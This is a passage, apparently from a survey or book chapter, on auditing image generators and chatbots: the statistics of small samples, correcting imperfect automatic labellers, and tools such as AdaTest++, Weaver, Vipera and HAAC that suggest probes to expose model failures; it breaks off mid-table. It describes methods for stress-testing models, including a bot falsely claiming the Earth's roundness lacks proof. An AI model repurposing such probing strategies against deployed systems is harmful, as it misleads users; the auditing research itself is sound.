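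Few people made full use of these controls. In the controlled experiment, 24 participants audited Stable Diffusion XL with automatic labelling, and many noticed mistakes. Only about half of them tried to correct the labels or asked for a relabelling with different wording, and many ended up trusting wrong results. One participant used an audit report meant to cover the image generator to complain about the labelling. Time pressure may explain some of this, because participants had 15 minutes with each version of the tool and were told to collect as many insights as possible. Huang and colleagues suggest that future tools show the labeller's confidence, explain its labels and make corrections easier.

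Even a careful auditor can miss labelling errors by checking only one bar. Pointing at the "female" bar reveals men mislabelled as women, but not women mislabelled as men, who are in the "male" bar. If a value surprisingly never occurs, the auditor has to look through the other bars for mislabelled examples of it.

### None out of fifteen

Suppose the labels are right and all 15 doctors are men. By the formula for the chance of seeing a behaviour, a generator that draws a woman with probability p produces no women in 15 independent images with probability (1 − p)^15. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

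(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.181

The generator could draw women for about 18% of doctors and still produce 15 men in a row one time in 20. The 3/n shortcut, where n is the number of images, gives 20%. To lower this upper limit to 5%, the auditor needs 59 images without a woman.

The same 15 images are strong evidence that the generator favours men, because one that drew men and women equally often would produce all men in only about one of every 33,000 sets of 15 images. They are weak evidence that it never draws a woman, but a reader could reach either conclusion from a chart with a single bar.

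Differences between prompts need similar caution. Suppose that 5 of 15 doctors and 8 of 15 surgeons are women. If the prompt made no difference and the 13 women were spread at random over the 30 images, the two groups would differ by at least three women about 46% of the time. A split of 3 and 10 would be much more convincing, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

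### What an imperfect labeller does to a count

A labeller can miss a behaviour that is present or report one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of outputs with the behaviour that it labels correctly, and specificity is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it labels correctly.

If a behaviour appears in 2% of outputs and a labeller has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then among 1,000 outputs, 20 show the behaviour and the labeller finds 18 of them. It also wrongly marks 98 of the other 980. It therefore reports 116 cases, or 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. Although the labeller is right about 90% of all outputs, only 18 of the 116 it marks, about one in six, show the behaviour.

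| True rate | Reported rate, 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | Reported rate, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 81.1% |

For rare behaviours, a labeller's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity, because almost all outputs lack the behaviour and could be wrongly flagged. With 90% specificity, the reported rate is nearly the same whether a behaviour never occurs or occurs in 2% of outputs.

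The error can also go the other way. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, where the same arithmetic applies. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher. An auditor who compares two generators with such a labeller will usually see a smaller difference between their rates than there really is.

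### Correcting the count

If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, the distortion can be undone. Let t be the true rate, r the reported rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The reported rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

r = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8 = 0.02, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if a + b is greater than 1, meaning the labeller does better than guessing. It can also give a negative answer. A reported rate of 8% would give −2.5%, which means the labeller's error rates are slightly off or the sample contained unusually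 few false alarms.

To estimate a and b, a person labels some outputs without seeing the labeller's answers. If the person finds the behaviour in 100 outputs and the labeller marked 90 of them, a is 90%. If the person finds no sign of it in another 100 and the labeller left 90 of those unmarked, b is 90%.

An auditor reading outputs at random would need to read about 5,000 to find 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of them. Lee and colleagues show that the hand-labelled set does not need the same mix as the audit, provided the labeller's error rates are the same in both. The auditor can therefore generate extra examples, for instance by asking for "a female doctor", although these images may be easier to label than those in the audit. Taking examples only from outputs that the labeller marked as showing the behaviour would not work, because its sensitivity would always appear to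 be 100%.

The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs labelled automatically, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled outputs without and with the behaviour. With n = 1,000 and 100 hand-labelled outputs of each kind, the 2% estimate has a margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so it helps to check more outputs without the behaviour. By a rule that Lee and colleagues derive, the best division of the 200 is about 177 without and 23 with, which reduces the margin to about 6 points.

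Reading 200 randomly chosen outputs by hand would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For rare behaviours, therefore, hand labels are better used to measure the rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected labeller does better than people alone for the same number of hand labels. With 90% sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited number of outputs, it does so only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

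An inaccurate labeller can still help an auditor find rare cases. In the example, an auditor would find 18 real cases by checking the 116 marked outputs, but only two or three by checking 116 random ones. Linked views make this easy because the auditor can go from the bar to the marked images and discard the false alarms.

### When errors differ between groups

Auditors often care more about the difference between two groups than about the rate in either one. If the labeller makes the same mistakes equally often in both groups, the measured difference will be smaller than the real one but in the same direction. If its mistakes differ between the groups, it can create a difference where none exists.

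Suppose 30% of the doctors and 30% of the nurses in a set of pictures are women, and the labeller tends to label doctors as men and nurses as women. Among doctors, it labels 80% of the women and 95% of the men correctly, so it labels 27.5% of all doctors as women. Among nurses, it labels 95% of the women and 80% of the men correctly, so it labels 42.5% of all nurses as women. The chart shows a gap of 15 points, although the true gap is zero.

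Correcting the reported rates with the labeller's average error rates would make this worse. The average sensitivity and specificity are both 87.5%, so the corrected rates are 20% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. Correcting each group with its own error rates gives 30% for both. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.75 here. This magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and the effect is larger for a weaker labeller.

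*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and two larger models judged the answers. On biology questions, one judge's value of a + b − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The other judge's values were 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. On mathematics, the judges' error rates for the two models were much more alike, and the corrected estimates did relatively well.

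Fiedler recommends estimating a + b − 1 separately for each group and reporting it with its uncertainty. If the values clearly differ, the groups should not share a correction. Another method starts from the rate in the hand-labelled outputs and uses the labeller only to adjust it. It remained reliable in Fiedler's simulations even when the error rates differed, but it needs hand labels from every group. An auditor comparing ten occupations would therefore need ten hand-labelled sets, and producing them would take up much of the time the labeller was supposed to save.

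All these methods treat the human labels as correct. This is reasonable for labels of objects such as stethoscopes but less so for a criterion such as "demeaning", on which people disagree.

### What people notice when comparing two prompts

People can also compare outputs without labels. WeAudit, a web tool built by Deng and colleagues, shows the images from two prompts side by side and keeps a list of the user's earlier prompts and their images. Users who find something they consider harmful fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

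Deng and colleagues tested the tool with 45 students at a US university, who came from fields including engineering, design and public policy. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion 2.0 on their own, then filled in a survey and joined a group discussion. For the next three weeks, they could comment on one another's reports in an online forum.

A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for the prompt "Pakistani people" until seeing them next to the pictures for "Indian people". The first set then looked clearly worse in quality, which the student reported as unfair. Other students noticed problems only when they looked back through their earlier prompts.

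The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the outputs of different prompts. They spent on average 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page. These figures show that people readily use side-by-side comparison, but every student had it, so it's unclear how many problems they would have found without it. The tool's built-in examples may also have encouraged comparison, since some were pairs, such as a politician and a politician's secretary. One student wrote a report on professional and unprofessional headshots straight after viewing an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles.

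Chance differences can affect a side-by-side view as they do a bar chart, and someone who has just noticed a contrast may not think to generate more images. To check the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful, and on average about 80% agreed. This shows that most of the reports were understandable, but it doesn't show that the differences would reappear in new images.

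The check also shows how hard it is to find true labels for harm. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm described in a report, but most of the online workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of groups that few of the workers belonged to. A labeller calibrated to the workers' majority view would miss the same harms.

### Reading many texts at once

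A person can take in 15 pictures at a glance but needs several minutes to read 15 paragraphs. Early tools for comparing text outputs kept the full text and marked the similarities. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who worked with language models. All eight read outputs by hand, often in a spreadsheet, and one company founder had printed out a thousand. The researchers built an interface that shows the outputs in a grid and gives the same colour to sentences with similar wording and position in the text.

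In one experiment, 24 graduate students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more with a new interface than with a plain list. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers did not test whether the differences would hold in new answers. When the task was to choose among nine versions of an email, the interface made no measurable difference, probably because people could read all nine.

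GROVE, the tool that draws the branching diagrams in *Beyond One Output*, merges the outputs themselves. It treats each output as a chain of words and compares words from different outputs by their embeddings. It subtracts 1/20 from the similarity of two words for every place by which their positions differ, and merges the words if the result is above 0.5. Two words with a similarity of 0.8 will merge if they are two places apart (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) but not if they are eight places apart (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). GROVE compares very common words such as "the" by their neighbours instead.

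The diagram reads from left to right, and words shared by many outputs are larger and closer to the middle. Each output has its own continuous line, so that readers don't follow the start of one output into the end of another and read a sentence the model never generated. When the researchers asked for short biographies of invented historical figures, the diagram showed at once that most of the figures were called Elara. The diagram is linked to a list of the original texts, and selecting a word picks out the outputs that contain it.

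Three online experiments compared the diagram with a plain list. Participants acted as game designers working on prompts for fantasy monsters and places, and each person used both displays. A positive number in the table means that the diagram did better.

| Task | People in the analysis | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 of 47 | +12 (3 to 21) |
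| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 of 44 | −5.7 (−9.8 to −1.5) |
| Answer questions comparing 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 of 40 | −10 (−16 to −4) |

In the last two tasks, people answered questions such as which name appeared most often, what share of outputs mentioned it, or which prompt had produced a given sentence. On the first task, people were also about 11 seconds faster per question with the diagram, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The analysis excluded people who ran out of time on one of the displays. This removed 18 of the 44 people in the second experiment, so its result may not hold for slower readers.

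The first task also had an imperfect answer key. The two sets came from the same prompt with slightly different randomness settings, and the researchers counted the set with the higher setting as the more varied one. In a small sample, the set with the lower setting may sometimes vary more.

In all three experiments, participants said that the diagram gave them a better understanding of the range of outputs, even though they answered more questions correctly with the list in two of them. People can therefore make more mistakes with an interface that they find more informative.

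The diagram works best for short outputs with a similar structure. For long and varied texts, such as stories about Seattle, it becomes too cluttered to show anything except that the texts differ. GROVE has a slider that fades words found in few outputs, which makes the main patterns easier to see. An auditor looking for rare failures should leave it off, since it would fade the words that reveal them.

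## Suggestions for what to test next

Charts and side-by-side views show outputs the auditor already has. To continue, the auditor needs another prompt or criterion, and can quickly run out of ideas. Several tools therefore use a language model to propose the next step. The proposals depend mostly on what the tool gives that model. A model that receives the auditor's earlier tests will write more tests of the same kind, and one that receives a list of categories will seldom suggest anything outside it.

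### Climbing towards failures

AdaTest++ extends AdaTest, a tool for testing programs that process text, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) presented in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. Each test pairs an input with an expectation about the output. For example, a program that sorts sentences by sentiment should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test also has a failure score. For a sentiment program, the score can be the probability the program gives to the wrong label. For generated text, a second program can judge the output.

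AdaTest proposes new tests in a loop:

1. The tool picks seven tests from the topic the user is working on. It takes account of failure scores and variety, adds some randomness, and tends to put high-scoring tests last, where they influence the language model most.
2. The language model continues the list, typically with 25 to 150 new tests.
3. The tool runs them all on the target model and sorts them by failure score.
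4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them under a topic. The tool can then use these tests in the next round.

The sorting saves a lot of reading. If 2% of proposals expose a fault, 87% of batches of 100 will contain at least one that does, and the user will find it near the top of the list. However, the user sees only the worst cases from each batch, so the share of failures among the saved tests does not measure how often the target model fails in general.

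Over several rounds, the loop moves towards failures. One user began with "This is not good", which the sentiment program correctly gave no chance of being positive. The user then accepted suggested sentences about disappointing pizza and escargot, which the program gave a 28% and a 60% chance of being positive. It gave the next sentence, a complaint about eggs, a 94% chance.

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a simple box that showed the target model's output while they typed. The second comparison is weaker because they always used the box first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest for ten.

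The loop can also keep the user stuck on one kind of failure. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of testing to hill-climbing, where a walker who only steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill and may never see a higher one. A user who starts with negated sentences will collect more and more failures about negation, while the program's trouble with, say, sarcasm goes unnoticed. Even when the user opens a new, empty topic, AdaTest uses tests from neighbouring topics as examples.

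### A topic tree, a request box and five templates

Rastogi and colleagues saw that AdaTest's users could not tell what the language model would treat as similar, and could do little to steer it except change the examples. AdaTest++ therefore adds a box where users can ask for tests in plain words, for example by requesting sentences about friendship. It also keeps a tree of topics on screen, with the number of passing tests in green and failing tests in red beside each topic. If "religion" has 12 failures and "age" has no tests, the auditor can see what to test next.

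To help people write good requests, Rastogi's team watched six researchers audit a sentiment program. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Their two main strategies were to start from what they already knew, for instance that such programs handle negation badly, and to explain a failure and then test the explanation. One expert saw the program label a sentence as positive although it described a best friend getting married without inviting the speaker, and guessed that the program would fail whenever a happy first half came before an unhappy second half. The team turned these strategies into five templates, which users of AdaTest++ can choose from a menu and edit.

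| Template | What the auditor fills in | Example based on the experts' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Style and subject | A type of sentence and something it should mention | Stereotypes that mention religion |
| Phrase | A phrase, a style and a sample sentence | Sentences with no openly positive words, such as "She navigates competing interests" |
| Pattern | A sentence with a gap to fill | An employee who tries hard, but has some slight fault |
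| Similar tests | A selection of saved tests | Several failures that may share a cause |
| List of types | A subject area | Controversial topics on Reddit |

The list of types is the template most likely to suggest tests the auditor had not thought of, because it needs only a broad subject. The style, phrase and pattern templates need a more specific idea, and the quality of the tests depends on that idea. If the auditor asks only for sentences that show bias, as one participant did with Mormons, the tool will supply evidence for only one side of the question.

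### Six practitioners and thirty minutes

Rastogi and colleagues then tested AdaTest++ with six practitioners from a large technology company. Each watched a ten-minute introduction, practised for five minutes and audited alone for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-based bias in a commercial sentiment analysis program, and the other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The table shows the average per person.

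| | Sentiment program | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures written by hand | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from AdaTest's "similar tests" | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from the style, phrase and pattern templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The paper reports 0.83 failures a minute, although the averages in the table work out at 0.79. With the language model's help, participants found 80% of the failures in the sentiment program and 64% of those in the bot. They used its suggestions heavily, but there was no comparison group to show how many failures they would have found without them. Earlier studies, on simpler tasks, measured 0.2 to 0.5 failures a minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest. The study therefore gives no evidence that people find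 failures faster with AdaTest++ than with AdaTest.

In the sessions, one participant suspected that the bot would invent false proofs, and used the pattern template to request questions that demanded proof of well-known facts. When asked about the shape of the Earth, the bot answered that there was no scientific proof that it was round and that the evidence came from myths and legends. Suggestions also exposed faults that people were not looking for, such as a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas that another participant came across while exploring something else. The two participants who created the most topics both relied heavily on suggestions.

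The six auditors created 27 topics, and only two overlapped, so the tool evidently did not lead everyone to the same topics. The small overlap also suggests that each auditor saw only a small part of what there was to find, and that a seventh would probably have added more topics. Some of the difference is due to the two tasks.

The 13 topics that the sentiment group received at the start were also suggestions. This group skipped open exploration and created fewer topics of its own than the bot group, but saved more failures. Rastogi and colleagues think the ready-made list encouraged people to start from a theory and look for examples. That seems likely, but the two groups had different targets and only three members each.

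Two other difficulties could affect any tool of this kind. First, some participants had a hunch but could not phrase it as a request. One, who was looking for bias in sentences about religion, said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere". Second, GPT-3 wrote both the suggestions and the bot's answers, so its suggested questions might leave out subjects it knew little about, even though its answers on those subjects would probably be among its worst.

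### Suggestions that are far apart

Yang and colleagues built a tool called Weaver to counter hill-climbing. It proposes concepts to test instead of finished tests. The user enters a starting concept, such as "climate change", and a language model answers a set of standard questions about it, such as what types of it exist or what motivates it. The answers form a tree of related concepts. The full tree would overwhelm most users, so Weaver first shows only ten concepts, which should be relevant to the starting concept and different from one another. It looks for the set with the highest total of

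(sum of the distances between all pairs of concepts) + α × (sum of the concepts' relevance)

where α sets how much relevance counts. The distances come from embeddings. For relevance, Weaver uses a small language model to measure how natural it sounds to state that the concept often occurs in the context of the starting one.

Suppose Weaver has to choose two of three concepts, with α = 1. "Rising sea level" has a relevance of 0.9, "warmer sea surface" 0.8 and "waste management" 0.5. The two sea concepts are only 0.2 apart, while waste management is 0.8 from the first and 0.7 from the second. A pair's score is the distance between its concepts plus their relevance, so the sea concepts score 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.9. Rising sea level and waste management score 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.2, the highest of any pair, so Weaver picks them, although waste management is the least relevant concept. With a real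 list, comparing every possible set would take too long, so the software removes the concept that adds least to the total, recalculates, and repeats until ten are left.

Twenty graduate students each used Weaver for 30 minutes and a version without its concept suggestions for another 30, in varying order. Both versions included AdaTest's suggested tests. Students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing with Weaver, but found about 11 failing tests with either version. Yang's team expects Weaver's users to find more failing tests in longer sessions, when the others run out of concepts, but did not test this. Students spent the last five minutes of each session only picking or writing concepts for future testing, which is easier with a list on the screen. The higher count therefore includes concepts that nobody had tried on the target model.

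In a check on four subjects, Weaver's trees contained 91% of the concepts that people had collected by other means. Most of the missing concepts were very specific or combined two ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. An auditor can build such combinations by hand, because both halves are usually in the tree. The check used only concepts that people had already named, so a further study could test whether Weaver can propose concepts that people tend to overlook.

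### Contrasting two pictures

To suggest a new criterion, Vipera has a language model look for a notable difference between two of the generated images and rate its confidence that it has found one. Vipera shows the suggestion only once that rating passes a threshold, which may take several attempts. It then highlights the two images and offers a criterion to add to the tree. In Huang and colleagues' doctor audit example, one doctor has a stethoscope and another does not, so the tool suggests "stethoscope". To steer the search, the auditor can choose a keyword from a list written by the model or type a new one.

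The method can find only what varies. If a feature appears in a share p of the images, two randomly chosen images differ on it with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

The chance that only one of two randomly chosen images has a feature is 50% if the feature appears in half the images, 18% if it appears in a tenth, about 4% if it appears in one in fifty, and zero if it appears in all of them. In the doctor audit, all 15 doctors were men, so no pair of images would have led the tool to suggest gender, the most important criterion in that audit. The imagined auditor had already thought of gender, but someone who relied only on the tool's suggestions might have checked for stethoscopes and missed it.

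Vipera's suggested prompts, which replace a word or phrase such as "doctor" with "nurse" and keep the existing criteria, can make up for this weakness. A feature that never varies among doctors may then stand out because the nurses lack it. The comparison works best when the prompts differ in only one respect. Two participants in the 24-person experiment complained that the suggested prompts changed too much at once.

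Copying criteria also has a drawback, because the "nurse" branch starts with the questions the auditor asked about doctors, which may not be the ones that matter for nurses. If the generator tends to draw nurses smiling and doctors looking serious, the auditor still has to notice this or wait for a suggestion that happens to contrast a smiling nurse with a serious one.

In the full version of Vipera, the language model suggested 78.4% of the criteria and 50.8% of the prompts that participants used. In a version with suggestions but no tree, the shares were 87.2% and 61.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that people want more control over prompts than over criteria. Another possible reason for the difference is that a new prompt means waiting for images, whereas a new criterion only adds a chart. Five participants found that the suggestions became repetitive, dull or senseless over time. Few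 found the keywords useful, and two described steering the model by hand as demanding.

### Probes with a strategy and a reason

Park and colleagues built HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration) to audit a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. Its Scenario Generator suggests probes, which are messages meant to expose a fault. The auditor can first describe an imaginary shopper, choose a product and select types of failure to look for, such as bias, invented facts or mishandled personal data. A language model can fill in any of these fields if the auditor asks.

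The generator combines these choices with a fixed list of strategies, a table of the failures that each strategy tends to expose, and an example of each relevant strategy. It then writes three probes, and its instructions require a different strategy for each so that they don't repeat the same idea. Each probe comes with the name of its strategy and one sentence explaining what it should reveal. The explanation lets an auditor judge the idea behind a probe and apply it to other products, which is harder with AdaTest's bare list of sentences. The auditor can send a probe, edit it, ask for others or write a new one.

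The fixed list also limits the search, because the generator has no instructions for strategies or failures outside it. As in the GPT-3 audit, the auditing tool and the target were closely related. The Scenario Generator ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopping chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5.

A description of a person can also be the main input. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), an auditor writes a persona, with details such as an occupation and a background, and a language model rewrites test prompts from that person's point of view. The software can also invent personas. It scores how well each new persona suits the prompt, from 0 to 1, and keeps it if it scores at least as high as the current one. Accepting ties makes the software less likely to settle on a single persona. The 11 practitioners who tried the tool said that its suggestions gave them new ideas even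 when they did not follow them closely. Those who wrote personas in the first person were more reluctant to pursue harmful content.

### Seventy-one students

Park and colleagues tested HAAC with 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done this kind of audit. Each student audited the shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with help and 12 minutes without, and 35 of them started without. The auditing page had no map, tree or chart in either condition, so the experiment tests suggestions, not visualisation. It also doesn't test the Scenario Generator alone, because the help included a Detector that flagged possible failures in the conversation and a Report Generator that drafted the student's report.

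| Average per student | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes judged successful | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Probes sent | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Different strategies | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The success rate more than tripled. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes in either condition. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences in success, strategies and product categories were statistically significant, but the difference in types of failure was not.

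The researchers suggest that in future studies, experts should judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help. In this study, "success" meant that the student concluded the chatbot had failed, and a language model extracted that conclusion from the student's notes and report. Students with help had seen the Detector's verdict before they concluded anything, and the Report Generator had usually written their report. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra successes may therefore come from a change in how students judged the replies.

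Some of the gain in strategies came from the design of the generator, which has to make its three suggested probes different, so a student who sent all three would normally use three strategies. Students also sent more probes with help, and the number of strategies per probe hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.76. Even without help, the students together tried every strategy and every type of failure at least once. With help, they spread their effort more evenly, and the number of students who used the median strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. Suggestions of this kind are therefore likely to help an auditor working alone more than a large group.

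### Following suggestions and getting stuck on them

Using the Scenario Generator was optional. Of the 71 students, 21 ignored it, 33 sent only its probes, and 17 mixed its probes with their own. The generated probes succeeded 34 times out of 178 (19.1%), and the probes that students wrote themselves while help was available succeeded 17 times out of 132 (12.9%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

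The students' own probes succeeded much more often when help was available. Without help, only 11 of 248 succeeded (4.4%). Students may have learned from the examples. One said that coming up with prompts became much easier after some practice with the tool, and another said that the tool replaced random guessing with a more systematic approach. But the Detector and the drafted reports could also have raised the success rate, and the students who wrote their own probes had chosen to do so, so they may have been better at it from the start.

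Learning from examples can also narrow a search through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number a person encounters. Six students described something like this. One noticed that, after a few generated probes, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." Another wondered whether seeing examples so early had limited their thinking. More students were probably affected, since people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

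How much the suggestions helped seems to have depended on what the student already had in mind. Twenty-four students said the generator led them to ideas they might not have had, and ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective. One student found the suggestions very helpful as a starting point, but less so when they already had a clear idea. This is a reason for auditors to write down their own ideas before they look at a tool's. Park and colleagues propose that tools offer neglected strategies when an auditor needs support and otherwise leave room for the auditor's own experience. Huang and colleagues suggest warning users when suggestions start to repeat, or occasionally making the language model's choices more random. None of these remedies has been tested yet.

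### Accepting the machine's judgement

HAAC's other two aids offered students finished judgements to approve, and students usually accepted them unchanged. The Detector flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 probes that students sent with help. Students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those cases (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of the Report Generator's 160 drafts without changing a word. The reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for those written without help. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about them.

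These figures are hard to reconcile with the success rate, because students concluded that the chatbot had failed in only 51 of the 310 cases. They must have accepted the Detector's type of failure in many cases where they judged that the chatbot had coped. They also rated 133 cases as high or critical in severity, including at least 82 in which they had not concluded that the chatbot failed. Some students may have taken the labels to describe the harm they were looking for, not what the chatbot did. Others may have simply left the Detector's answer in place. Either way, counting severe cases would give a much worse impression of the chatbot than counting failures.

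The Detector helped some students, and one said it had caught several safety failures they would have missed. Others found that it flagged harmless conversations, which is plausible since it flagged 89% of them. A tool that flags so many conversations leaves people to do most of the sorting, and the students had only 12 minutes.

Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think with, such as a suggested probe, and help that does part of the thinking for them. They also interviewed four practitioners who evaluated AI systems at or with an online marketplace and who wanted to examine the auditing tools as closely as the chatbot. The practitioners asked when the list of strategies was last updated and why the generator had proposed a particular probe. One warned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages". The researchers recommend that audit records show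 which parts a machine wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the target and the auditing tools were used. If a record omits the Detector's version, for example, a drop in reported failures could mean either that the chatbot improved or that the Detector changed.

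## Guided and free exploration compared

A suggested prompt steers an auditor openly, while a red patch on a map or a missing branch in a tree also steers but leaves the auditor to work out what to do about it. Research on visual analytics, which combines automatic analysis with interactive displays, offers a way to describe how strongly an interface steers its users. *Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics*, by Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues, defines guidance as a computer-assisted process that actively helps users close a knowledge gap during an interactive session. Users may not know what result they are looking for, or they may know the result but not how to get it.

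An auditor who suspects that an image generator draws nearly all nurses as women needs only a way of counting. It is much harder for a tool to help an auditor who has a hundred pictures of nurses but no suspicion, because that auditor needs something to look for.

### Orienting, directing and prescribing

Ceneda and colleagues use a car to explain three degrees of guidance. In orienting, the car shows street names and points out traffic lights to a driver who knows the way. In directing, it gives turn-by-turn instructions, and perhaps some alternative routes, to a driver who doesn't know the way. In prescribing, the car drives itself, but the driver is free to take the wheel. The table applies the three degrees to auditing tools.

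| Degree | What the tool does | Examples in auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | Gives an overview and visual cues | Amplio's map of existing prompts; the pass and fail counts beside topics in AdaTest++ |
| Directing | Offers options that the user can ignore | Vipera's suggested criteria; HAAC's three probes; Hodoscope's reading list |
| Prescribing | Decides on the steps, though the user can interrupt | Docent's analysis plans, which the user can approve step by step |

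The definition leaves out help that does the user's reasoning for them, such as explaining what a display shows. HAAC's suggested probes are therefore guidance, but its Detector, which judges a conversation after it has taken place, is not. This distinction is useful because the students in HAAC's experiment mostly accepted the Detector's judgements unchanged but often ignored or replaced the probes.

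Ceneda and colleagues also argue that the degree of guidance should change during a session, increasing if users get lost and decreasing if they feel restricted. Users may not know that they have a knowledge gap, so the tool has to infer it from signs such as a long pause. In an audit, the tool could easily infer this incorrectly. One participant in Vipera's controlled experiment spent a long time on her first images because they were so bad that she wanted to evaluate them thoroughly. A tool that took this for confusion would have interrupted her evaluation.

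### Reasons to guide and reasons to hold back

Guidance can help auditors look for things they would not have thought of themselves. Without it, they tend to rely on intuition and experience, which lead them back to familiar problems. One participant in the Vipera study was used to viewing each image as a whole, and realised only when using the tree that an image could be broken down into separate elements. Extra time alone might not have led to that change of approach.

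One argument for free exploration is that auditors' own experience, which guidance tries to correct for, can help them recognise problems. The disabled reviewers who objected to the pictures of sad, inactive wheelchair users recognised the stereotype from their own lives. A language model that proposes criteria may not rank that stereotype as worth checking. Auditors also find things by accident, and they have less chance to do so when a tool fills their time with proposals.

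Huang and colleagues identified six sources of insight in their experiment: the tree, the suggestions, looking directly at images, comparing prompts, personal experience and luck. Only two are forms of guidance that Vipera added. Participants commonly combined almost all six sources, and experts did not differ noticeably from students.

One of the two participants who felt pressured by the tree preferred "free-form authoring" and felt that the tree limited it and made them feel less in control. Others using the same tool welcomed the structure because it made them feel more productive and confident, so a designer can't choose one amount of structure that suits everyone.

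### Four versions of Vipera

Huang and colleagues tested Vipera's two aids, the tree and the suggestions, separately and together. They recruited 20 students, who rated their familiarity with AI auditing at about 3 out of 5 on average, and four experts from universities and industry. Each participant audited Stable Diffusion XL with three of four versions of the tool.

| Version | Tree | Suggestions | Who used it |
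|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | All 24, first |
| B | Yes | No | 12 people, second |
| C | No | Yes | The other 12, second |
| D | Yes | Yes | All 24, third |

Version A still let participants add criteria, used a model to label the images, and showed bar charts on a list of cards. The experiment therefore compared more guidance with less, and no participant worked with only a prompt box and the images.

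Before using each version, participants had a tutorial and up to five minutes of practice. They then had 15 minutes to collect as many insights as possible, thinking aloud and taking notes for a report. Each started from one of four prompts, about a wedding couple, a family picnic, Olympic athletes or a chef, and could write more prompts on the same topic. They kept the same starting prompt throughout and could reuse their own prompts. The whole session lasted about 90 minutes.

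| | A: neither | B: tree | C: suggestions | D: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
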